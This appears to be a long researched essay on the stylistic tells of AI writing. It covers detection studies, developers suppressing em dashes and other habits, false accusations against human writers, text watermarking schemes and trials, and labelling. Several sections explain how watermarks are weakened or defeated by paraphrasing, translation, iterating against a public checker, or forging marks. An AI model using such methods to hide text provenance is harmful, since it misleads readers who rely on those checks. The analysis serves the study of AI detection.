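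Shorter and more ordinary texts have hidden regularities too. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 simple features in about 45,000 texts by people and eight models, from Wikipedia articles to Reddit answers. The machine texts were higher on the two features that were useful almost everywhere, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly a text uses its different words). A classifier using all 14 features was right 91.7% of the time.

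Few readers would notice that a page has high entropy, so a developer responding to complaints has no particular reason to change it. But this statistical sign is weaker in some models. Detection accuracy was 99% for a small Qwen model, 82% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 79% for both OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4-mini. Features may fade as models change, even if nobody set out to suppress them.

Shan and colleagues also had three models edit 1,000 human texts in ways ranging from correcting grammar to adding detail. The edited texts didn't move towards the machine footprint. Their vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and their entropy fell. The biggest change was a fall in the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, a measure that had barely mattered for recognising machine-written text.

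The 14 features separated edited texts from untouched human ones with an AUROC of only 80, while EditLens, a detector trained to recognise editing, reached 97. Editing shifts a text in a fairly consistent direction, but people's writing probably varies so much that the shift is hard to see without the original. A letter that a chatbot polished therefore carries different evidence from one that a chatbot wrote, and a reader looking for signs of chatbot writing will often miss the polishing.

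### When the text is very short

Most of this evidence depends on longer texts. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used German chat messages cut to 25 words. Students wrote some of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. The students said what still sounded like AI in the models' messages, and the models revised those messages to remove it.

Laubrock then asked a range of open models to judge whether a person or an AI had written each message. The revision made no real difference, changing the AUROC by at most four points in any model. But this is weak evidence about whether suppression works, because the models' judgments were close to chance or worse even before the revision. The markers the students had named, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation, were also poor evidence in messages this short.

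Several of the models tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. They treated long words and frequent adjectives as signs of AI, although in these messages both were more typical of humans. Their predictions seem to have reflected a stereotype of AI writing that didn't fit a chat between friends, similar to the one held by people who suspect any fancy word.

The messages did contain detectable traces of AI writing. A classifier trained on word frequencies in other messages from the same set reached an AUROC of about 89, and people in a separate experiment reached 82 across revised and unrevised messages combined. EditLens, trained on English texts, reached only 57 on the messages but 99 on German textbook summaries. The detectors available to readers may therefore miss traces that software could in principle detect.

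The signs of AI writing also vary with the kind of text. Laubrock trained classifiers on newspaper articles, using the internal activity of several models. When applied to the chat messages, the classifiers tended to rank human messages as more machine-like than machine-written ones. A developer who suppresses the signs found in news articles may therefore leave those in text messages unchanged, or even make them stronger.

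### Light suppression and deep imitation

Detectors still worked after light suppression, which removes the habits people have noticed and leaves the rest of the chatbot style alone. They failed after deep imitation, which replaces that style with the style of particular people.

Released models have so far had mostly light suppression. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, lost its dashes but kept thousands of other tells. An ordinary reader knows a handful of signs and may never use a detector, so the dashes could have been the only useful evidence they had. An editor or a teacher with good software loses very little. Light suppression therefore mostly affects the people who were already worst at identifying AI writing.

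Deep imitation also leaves editors and teachers with few ways to detect AI writing. It hasn't beaten every method, since the fine-tuned passages were at most 450 words long and nobody has shown that a fine-tuned model can plot a whole story as a person would. Plot choices may therefore still help identify longer AI-written stories, but they don't help with shorter texts such as letters and reviews.

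Removing patterns that only software can find usually suggests an intent to conceal, but in the fine-tuning study, Chakrabarty and colleagues did it unintentionally. They trained models to write like good authors, and the detectors stopped working as a side effect. A company that wanted only to satisfy demanding readers might do the same without trying to deceive anybody, so an undetectable model is weak evidence that its developer is dishonest. But the developer can no longer tell readers that software will catch what they miss, unless it has added something that doesn't depend on style, such as a watermark.

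## Preference tests, complaints and false accusations: what the signs cost users and writers

Removing the signs of AI writing takes some evidence away from readers, but leaving them in also causes problems. Regular chatbot users have to read the same phrases day after day, and writers who have never used a chatbot may be accused of using one because they like dashes. The worse these problems are, the stronger the case for removing the signs.

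### The reasons developers give

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would leave out em dashes for users who asked it to in their custom instructions, the preferences a user saves once for all conversations. ChatGPT had previously used them despite such requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to*. The change is hard to object to, since ChatGPT should leave out dashes when a user asks it to.

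Some of the people who asked for fewer dashes just disliked them, and others presumably wanted to pass the text off as their own. Engadget's coverage focused first on readers, who might now have to look more closely to tell whether AI wrote something. But most people never change their settings, so an optional change removes fewer dashes from what readers see than a new default would.

Anthropic's reasons mostly concern the reader's experience. The company supplied a paragraph that users can add to a prompt when Claude Fable 5.1's writing gets too dense, and DAIR.AI Academy reproduces it in the tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*. In the paragraph, Anthropic tells the model to avoid mannered prose, such as "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". Anthropic objects that such prose "makes the reader work harder so the writer can perform", and that metaphors are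 imprecise because they bring in associations the writer didn't choose. In the tutorial's example, customers of a budgeting app read that automatic imports will give their budget "a clearer runway", and have to work out that the imports will save them time.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a related rule in the September 2026 standing instructions for Anthropic's consumer apps. Claude should avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because these words "come off as disingenuous". In the same instructions, a sample reply about a cartoon hedgehog contains an em dash, the best-known sign of AI writing. A company trying to hide where its text came from would probably have started by removing em dashes. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons two months later, when Fable 5.2 almost stopped using them.

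Some habits obviously make writing harder to understand. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to an earlier model, warns that after a long job the model may report its results in chains of arrows and in labels it made up along the way. Readers can't understand these labels if the model never explained them. Anthropic suggests telling the model, "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear."

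A blogger at slhck.info (2026) makes a similar complaint about documents that Claude has revised. The blogger says Claude argues against an earlier version that the reader never saw, with headings such as "What was wrong", and leaves out context the reader needs. This is one user's complaint, but anyone with such a document can check whether it's fair.

### Do the signs make writing worse?

Complaints come from annoyed people and don't show how many others are content. Corrections by professional writers are better evidence. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to correct 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, of which 28% fixed awkward wording, 20% poor sentence structure, 18% needless explanation and 17% clichés.

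The researchers then used examples of these edits to have the models correct their own paragraphs. One model replaced "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" with "he remained confused". Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing which was which: the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. In 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60% of the time. The model's edit was usually in between.

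So professional writers prefer machine prose with its habits edited out, even when a machine does the editing. But the judges had already spent a long time marking such faults, which must have made them quicker to notice and dislike them, although none of them judged a paragraph they had seen before. The edits also changed more than style. By the researchers' rough measure, 30% of the edits that weren't simple deletions changed the meaning, and some writers added details that made a paragraph more interesting. And because the test measured preference, it doesn't show that the edits made the prose easier to read.

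General readers don't seem to share the professionals' dislike. In the later fine-tuning study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, they mildly preferred prose from prompted models to prose from trained writers. Juzek and Ward's participants slightly preferred abstracts with more of the overused words.

These results may be compatible with users' complaints, because the readers in both studies judged short passages one comparison at a time. A metaphor that seems careful in a single paragraph can seem like a tic when it appears every morning for a month. If that is right, raters who compare single answers will keep rewarding habits that regular users come to hate. A better test would be to give people the same chatbot for a month, with and without its habits, and ask which version they want to keep. None of these experiments did that, so the evidence about repetition is still mostly complaints.

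The evidence that em dashes do harm is even weaker, since none of these studies tested whether dashes alone make a text harder to read. Mustafa Ocal, who researches AI detection at Florida International University, suspects that banning them makes a model's writing a bit flatter, because the ban steers it away from its most probable phrasing. That is only a theory, and Fable 5.2's low rating for naturalness neither confirms nor refutes it. Users who find dashes tiresome are still entitled to a chatbot that avoids them, but taste is a weaker reason than clarity.

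### What suspicion costs a writer

The signs also harm people who do their own writing. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) ran three experiments in which a total of 940 Americans judged human-written press releases attributed to invented freelancers. In half of the releases, the researchers made a few sentences wordier and swapped common words for rare ones, so that "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers".

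The rarer words generally made readers more suspicious that AI had written the text. In the third experiment, readers who were sure that a person had written it rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for readers who were sure it was AI.

That gap probably overstates the effect of suspicion alone. The researchers chose which press releases got the rarer words, but they couldn't choose which ones a reader would suspect. A dull press release may lead a reader both to mark it down and to suspect that AI wrote it. The researchers had also told everyone that the freelancers might have used AI. Even so, the gap is 35 points, so suspicion could still do substantial harm to people who did nothing wrong.

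Suspicion also varied somewhat with who the writer seemed to be. Readers suspected 42.2% of the texts with a man's name and photograph and 35.3% of those with a woman's. The figures were 42.0% for freelancers presented as East Asian and 35.1% for white Americans, though that difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the wording. Readers suspected Black and white freelancers about equally.

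Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. On 17 May 2026 Nike posted a tribute to the tennis player Jannik Sinner that ended "This isn't just history—it's his story in the making". Drucker (2026) reports in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* that social media users accused the company of using AI, but doesn't say whether they were right. The sentence has two well-known signs of AI writing, the em dash and "isn't just", and two are better evidence than one. But advertising copywriters often used "isn't just" long before chatbots.

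The case therefore shows only that one sentence can be enough for strangers to accuse a large company in public, and the accusation may have been true. It also isn't evidence of how common such accusations are, because nobody reports on the brand posts with dashes that drew no comment.

Lia Erisson, a student at McGill University in Montreal, changed her writing style without waiting to be accused of using AI. In McGill OSS's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, she describes realising after ChatGPT's release that she already wrote like it, with long sentences, predictable patterns and frequent dashes. When teachers began using detectors, she gave up dashes, semicolons, groups of three and runs of long sentences because she "was not willing to risk being flagged".

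Erisson is the best source on her own motive, and her case reveals a cost that no count of accusations would include. But we can't tell from one student how many others have done the same. A colleague of Ocal's still uses dashes and refuses to change his style "just because AI exists".

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reported this. Some of the teenagers may have been guilty and unwilling to admit it, so 10% is not a measured rate of false accusations. But many of them would have to have lied for the problem to be small.

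### Detectors and writers with unusual English

Erisson feared detectors, and a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues showed that some people have good reason to. They tested seven widely used detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written but made almost no mistakes on the American ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis, includes the study as a chapter.

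Liang and colleagues blamed perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People with a limited vocabulary choose common words, which makes their essays as predictable as a machine's. The researchers tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. The detectors also flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

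Newer evaluations show less uniform results. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. All the manuscripts in their main test predated ChatGPT, so every flag was a mistake. One detector flagged 100% of them and another, Binoculars, flagged 0.0%.

A detector that flags everything is failing on academic prose at its usual setting, not singling out non-native writers. Park and colleagues also had no papers by native speakers for comparison. They had a second version of each manuscript, corrected by a professional editor, because the texts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Editing lowered the share of manuscripts flagged by the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%.

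*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) compared essays in Czech and found that non-native speakers wrote less predictably on average than native speakers, the opposite of the English result. Chambers and Kelley found only a small difference for autistic writers, whom many people believe detectors treat unfairly. An old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums about autism and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The researchers had to guess from the forum which writers were autistic, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

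An honest writer's risk of being falsely accused therefore depends heavily on which detector a teacher or publisher uses. The best current tools rarely flag human writing as AI, as Desai and colleagues' test showed, but worse ones remain freely available. Suppressing the stylistic signs in AI writing does little to reduce this risk. Detectors flagged the TOEFL candidates' essays because the candidates' own English was predictable, and removing dashes from ChatGPT's output wouldn't change that.

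### When people write like chatbots

A tell is useful only while people and machines write differently, and each is becoming more like the other. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. For Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, the study measured how much the complexity of the writing varied between texts each month. This variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. On Reddit and in the abstracts, increases in AI text also helped to predict later falls in variation, but in the news articles that link wasn't statistically significant.

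These trends alone don't show that people have changed how they write, because the collections included machine-written texts and the abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT. So the researchers also had three models polish 2,000 texts from before its release. The meaning stayed almost the same, but variation fell by 21% to 50% in the cases where the change was statistically significant.

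This weakens tells because people put their names to polished text and often regard it, reasonably, as their own. The invented word from earlier appears in 5% of a model's texts and 0.05% of people's, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a machine author by 100. If one person in 20 has a chatbot polish their writing, and the polished texts contain the word as often as the model's own, about 0.3% of people's texts will contain it, and seeing it will multiply the odds by only about 17. The real drop may be smaller, since Shan and colleagues found that edited texts don't closely resemble machine-written ones.

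Polishing also removes evidence that points to a particular person. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict writers' traits, such as age, politics and personality, and it did worse on the polished versions. It also predicted more often that the writer was older, male and a Democrat. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) notes that clues to a writer's mental health could become harder to find. A teacher who relies on knowing how a pupil usually writes will also have less evidence if the whole class uses the same tool.

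People pick up chatbots' words and use them unaided. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes and found that words ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In a separate experiment with 496 people, participants started using a chatbot's words after a short conversation with it. Newer models use "delve" less, so a reader who still treats it as a sign of AI will increasingly suspect human writers.

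### Does suppression protect honest writers?

One argument for suppression is that it would end accusations like the one against Nike. If models stopped using dashes, a dash would no longer be a reason to suspect anyone, and Erisson could use dashes again.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a school receives 1,000 essays and that machines wrote 100 of them. A teacher catches 80% of the machine-written essays and wrongly suspects 15% of the rest. That makes 80 correct suspicions and 135 wrong ones, so only 37% of the suspicions are right.

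Now suppose that the chatbots lose their best-known habits. What happens to the honest students depends on how the teacher reacts.

| Situation | Machine essays caught (of 100) | Honest students suspected (of 900) | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| After, the teacher still trusts the old signs | 40 | 135 | 23% |
| After, the teacher gives up the old signs | 40 | 45 | 47% |
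| After, the teacher becomes suspicious of everything | 60 | 270 | 18% |

Removing the signs from AI writing helps honest students only if the teacher stops relying on those signs. Otherwise, the teacher will suspect just as many honest students, and a larger share of the accusations will be wrong.

There is some evidence that people hold on to old signs. In June 2026 Drucker asked Ocal what else "screams" AI writing, and he named "delve into", which was already out of date. If someone who studies detection for a living still relies on it, we can hardly expect a busy teacher to keep up. The Czech experiment found that readers can learn when someone tells them whether they were right, but a teacher who suspects an essay seldom gets a reliable answer.

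Suspicion could also spread to ordinary text. When readers know that a chatbot's habits may have been suppressed, the absence of dashes no longer reassures them, and they may start looking for other signs. Kadoma and colleagues used long and rare words to raise suspicion, although such words were more typical of people than of machines in Jakesch and colleagues' profiles. Developers can't remove a habit their models never had, so suppression doesn't protect people with large vocabularies.

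The argument is strongest for the em dash, because the accusation is specific and the change in some models is large. Even then, honest writers benefit only once the people judging them know about the change. OpenAI published a long account of how it got rid of the goblins, though hardly anyone had used them to accuse a student. A developer that wants to protect human writers should be at least as public about removing the dash, and should tell people, especially teachers, that it is no longer a sign of AI writing.

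## Watermark trials: can a hidden mark replace visible signs?

When a developer removes the stylistic signs of AI writing, a watermark could still give software evidence that readers no longer have. One of the worst faults of those signs is that they also appear in the writing of people who like dashes or long words. These people would produce a watermark only by chance, and the developer can calculate the probability.

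### How the mark gets into the text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works at the point where software picks the model's next word:

1. The software combines the last word or few words of the text with a secret key, a long number that only the developer knows.
2. It uses the result to split the model's vocabulary at random into favoured words and the rest.
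3. It raises the model's score for each favoured word by a fixed amount and then picks a word as usual.
4. It makes a new split for the next word.

Because the split depends on the preceding words, no word is favoured everywhere. The key might favour "overcast" over "grey" in one sentence and "grey" over "overcast" in the next. A reader could therefore go through a lot of marked text without noticing a favourite word.

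Raising the scores of favoured words is gentler than banning all the others, which would fail when only one word is right. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the phrase "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Suppose the software adds 2 to each favoured word's score, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider moderate. This multiplies the word's odds against any word that isn't favoured by about 7.4. If two words were equally likely, the model now picks the favoured one about 88% of the time. But if "Mathematica" was 99.9% certain and isn't favoured, it is still more than 99% certain. So the mark builds up where the model has a real choice of words, and has almost no effect where it doesn't.

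### Counting the favoured words

To look for the mark, a checker needs the text and the key, but not the model. It repeats the split at every position, counts how many words were favoured and calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of words checked, G is the number of those that were favoured, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours at each word. A person writing without the key will use favoured words at about that rate by chance, so unmarked text should contain about γT of them. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from γT. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

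If a key favours half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the checker finds 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Roughly one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high by chance.

A 50-word text with the same proportion of favoured words would have 32.5 of them instead of the expected 25. The standard deviation is about 3.5, so z is about 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score that high by chance. A teacher who treated that score as proof would wrongly flag about 15 of 900 honest short answers. If the proportion of favoured words stays the same, a text has to be four times as long to double its score.

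A developer can make short watermarked texts easier to identify by having the model favour certain words more strongly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z-score above 5 from only 35 tokens (words or parts of words), using a method that compares several possible continuations before choosing one. But they warn that a stronger watermark may distort the text.

### The Gemini trial

Google's SynthID-Text instead runs a knockout tournament between candidate words. In an example from Raschka (2026), a model completing "The weather today is cold and…" gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. The software uses those probabilities to draw the entries for a three-round tournament, so "grey" will usually have several places. It then uses the key and the preceding words to assign each word a 0 or a 1 for each round. Entries meet in pairs, the higher number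 advances, and ties are settled at random. In the final, "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the model writes "grey". A checker with the key can work out the same numbers for every word in the text, and their average will be higher than in unmarked text.

Nature Asia describes two modes, one that sacrifices a little quality for a stronger mark and one that preserves quality. The second mode works because a key can change an individual choice without changing the average over all possible keys. Xiang Li, first author of the paper on OpenAI's newer watermark, explains the principle in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across all keys is still 50%.

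Google tested whether users would notice the watermark by adding it to some of Gemini's answers and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. Across about 20 million responses, the researchers found no statistically significant difference, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (October 2024). In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

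*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran the trial itself and published only overall results. Google also used the mode designed to leave each answer's probabilities unchanged, so equal ratings were mathematically expected. The trial is good evidence that the method can work in a busy product without annoying users. But user ratings can't show whether a checker would recognise an answer in somebody's essay a week later.

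Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, measuring text quality and detection. Adding the watermark changed the prose no more than running the same model again with different random numbers. But when the researchers set the checker to flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught only 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, and 56% to 59% of passages twice as long. They used a simpler checker than the trained one Google supplies. Google's deployed system may do better, but nobody outside the company can test it.

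### Why removing tells leaves the mark in place

A watermark doesn't depend on dashes, "delve" or any other visible habit of style. If Anthropic trains Claude to use commas instead of dashes, the watermarking software can still mark thousands of choices between words like "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic contrasts this with detection software such as Pangram, which looks for habits like "this isn't X, it's Y", while a watermark checker looks only for word choices that match the key.

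A company can remove the best-known visible sign of AI writing, the em dash, and still mark the text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the two released models that almost stopped using em dashes, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists both among the models that carry the watermark.

A watermark should survive even the deep imitation that Pangram and GPTZero failed to detect, because the software adds the mark as it picks each word, after training has shaped the style. If a company hosts the customised model and applies its watermark there, an imitation of Han Kang will carry the mark too.

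Style can still affect the watermark indirectly. Fable 5.2's replies are 43% shorter than its predecessor's, and a text that much shorter has a z-score about a quarter lower if nothing else changes. More predictable wording would also weaken the watermark, because the model would have fewer plausible words to choose from.

The timing of the changes matters more, because a developer suppresses tells by training or instruction before the software adds the mark, while a person who runs the finished text through a rewording tool may damage the mark. Watermarks therefore work well with suppression that developers do openly to improve the prose, and much less well with attempts to hide where a text came from.

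### What weakens the mark

Predictable text has little room for a watermark. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that a word with a 94% probability fills nearly every place in SynthID's tournament, so it wins regardless of the key. By the formula, reaching a z of 4 takes about 180 words if 65% of the words in a text are favoured, but 1,600 if predictable wording lowers the share to 55%.

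Computer code is an extreme case because a program often works only if the exact word is right. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The checker's AUROC for code was 55 on one model and 57 on the other, barely better than guessing. The same would apply to a list of dates or the instructions for a washing machine.

Editing weakens the mark because each replacement word does not reflect the key's preference and also changes the context the checker uses to work out the preferences for the next words. OpenAI tested its watermark on passages of 400 tokens. According to 樊, the checker caught 92% of them before editing and 66% after OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms. After a quarter of the words had changed, it caught 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

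An earlier result was more encouraging. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer's team, found that a watermark was still detectable after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, given about 800 tokens on average and a checker set to flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. The two results are compatible because the watermarks were different and paraphrases often keep short runs of the original words. Enough of those runs may survive in a long report, but most cover letters are shorter than 800 tokens.

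Translation damages the mark more because it replaces nearly every word. If another program translates Claude's essay into Polish, the mark disappears. Translation can also add a mark. If Claude translates a woman's Polish letter into English, it chooses every English word, so the letter carries Claude's mark even though the thoughts are hers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a similar worry about press releases that people draft and Claude tidies up. Anthropic says that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but that the checker can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

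The watermark is part of the software that picks words, not of the model itself, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it with software that doesn't add the mark. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proposes putting the mark inside the model. In tests on two small models, the strongest attack brought detection down to 50% only by making the text worthless. The robustness guarantee assumes that the attacker can't train an equally good model without a mark. The method also doesn't help with open models that people have already downloaded.

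Finally, each company uses its own key and sometimes its own method, so Anthropic's checker can't recognise even a marked text from ChatGPT. A reader who doesn't know which model to suspect would have to try every company's checker, and each one would add false flags. If ten checkers each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 10%.

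### Why OpenAI held back, and what changed

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before it released one. Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the company's internal documents, including an April 2023 survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

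The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, they suggest a conflict between readers, who would like to know what they are reading, and users, some of whom would rather readers didn't find out. OpenAI earns its money from users, so it had a commercial reason to wait.

OpenAI's public reasons were different. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, it said that the method was highly accurate and still worked after local changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or rewording all of it with another model. It also worried about people who write in a second language, which BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes as a risk of disproportionate harm to non-English speakers. People who rely on a chatbot to write good English would have the mark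 in their text more often, and others might hold it against them. This differs from the danger that the TOEFL candidates faced, because a watermark checker looks for a key and simple vocabulary doesn't affect the result.

The decision has since changed, at least in part. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The company planned to turn it on by default over the following weeks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union, where the law now requires such marks. Business customers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can choose to use it. The announcement doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users outside the EU.

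OpenAI still seems to see the same difficulties. It describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and its new test results confirm the old worry about rewording. But its commercial position has changed, because when every large company has to mark its text in the EU, a user there gains little by switching from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude to avoid the mark.

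Some earlier methods left the model no choice once the key and the preceding words were fixed, so repeated requests could produce the same answer. textGrain keeps some of the randomness by limiting how much the watermark may use, but this makes the watermark harder to detect. An independent analysis, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), confirms this. The checker still does fairly well on suitable prose. In OpenAI's tests on text about psychology, with a 1% target for false positives, it caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages.

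### Who can read the mark

By December 2026, several of the largest chatbot companies were watermarking text, but none of the three in the table let the public check for the watermark.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can use its checker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, plus some businesses |
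| Google | Most of its AI-generated text | Journalists, researchers and moderators |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and other text if business customers opt in | Approved researchers and organisations |

The description of Google's marking comes from Information Age. The entry on Google's checker relies on an unofficial guide, Neno Banana's *SynthID Watermarks*, so it is less certain than the other two. The French company Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which reports detection rates of 91% to 95% when the checker wrongly flags one text in 1,000.

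Any attentive reader can notice a tell, but finding a watermark requires a checker, and the company whose AI wrote the text decides who gets one. If a private watermark replaced the tells, only approved organisations would have the evidence. A school can apply to Anthropic, but an employer who suspects that AI wrote a cover letter probably can't. A volunteer who cleans up Wikipedia articles would have to persuade the company to approve an encyclopedia that has no staff editors.

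The woman whom "Karen" befriended in the bereavement group isn't on it either. Suppose each of Karen's messages contains 50 words and the mark is as strong as in the worked example. One message gives a z of only 2.1, but 40 messages checked together give about 13, far more than chance would produce. She would have the proof in her inbox but couldn't detect the mark.

She would also need a reason to check, and an invisible mark can't give her one the way an odd phrase might. For readers like her, a watermark can replace visible signs only if the email program or forum checks messages automatically and shows the result. That would require the companies to give much wider access to their checkers.

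A private watermark can still be honest. Anthropic announced its mark and explained how it works, and a fact-checker with access can share a result with the public. But a company can't answer complaints about the loss of visible signs by pointing to a mark that the people complaining aren't allowed to check.

### What public checkers would change

Public access to the checkers would let outsiders test the companies' claims. Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic will set its checker's threshold, choose who may use it and handle disputes about the results. If a university accuses a student based on a mark, the student can't repeat the test. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that a company could supply unmarked text to selected customers. Outsiders with a checker would have some chance of noticing.

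The trials couldn't settle whether a watermark identifies users. Anthropic says its mark contains no information about users, but a company could in principle give each customer a different key and see which one matched a text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no outside test could distinguish that arrangement from a single shared key, so checking would require an independent audit.

Companies keep their watermark detectors secret because a detector helps people who want to cheat. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains why they also guard the keys. OpenAI has accepted some of this risk for other media. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a tool that lets anyone check whether a picture or sound recording came from OpenAI. Text is harder because a person could keep changing a few words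 and use a public detector to see when the mark had gone.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) measured the risk using its own watermarks on open models. Access to a checker made attackers only slightly better at removing a mark. Forgery was the more serious problem. Someone with a checker could produce text that carried a company's mark but wasn't written by its model, then use the mark to discredit an honest student or a true news report.

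The paper proposes using two keys. The company releases a public checker for one and keeps the other private, so that in a dispute it can test the text against both. This caught most of the forgeries that had passed the public test. *DHMark* (2026) describes a more ambitious goal, which is to let anyone verify a mark but only the company create a valid one. Under either scheme, the woman in the bereavement group could test Karen's messages herself. With two keys, though, the company would still have to settle any serious accusation, even though it has an interest in the outcome.

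More checks would also mean more mistakes. Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays of about 150 words, of which one company's chatbot wrote 100. At the rates OpenAI reported for passages of that length, its checker would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. It would do much better than the teacher who relied on old tells. But if the cheats edited their essays enough to bring detection down to 17%, it would flag 17 correctly and the same nine wrongly, so about a third of the accusations would be false. A public checker that gave the strength of the evidence and warned about short texts would be safer than one that answered only yes or no, which would hide this difference in reliability.

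A negative result needs even more care. In the edited batch, 83 of the 974 essays that passed the check would still be machine-written. That is about 8.5%, compared with 10% before any checking. When OpenAI's public tool for pictures and sound finds no mark, it reports no conclusion about where the file came from, and a public checker for text should do the same.

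## Disclosure: experiments on labels and the rules that require them

Finding a watermark takes software, but anyone can read a label. Somebody has to add the label, though, usually the person who used the chatbot. Unlike a stylistic tell, which reached readers whether or not the sender wanted it to, a label reaches them only if the sender is willing to admit to using AI or a rule requires it. Much therefore depends on what the sender stands to lose by admitting it.

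### What owning up costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants judged people doing ordinary tasks, such as marking assignments or applying for a job, and trusted them less if they disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

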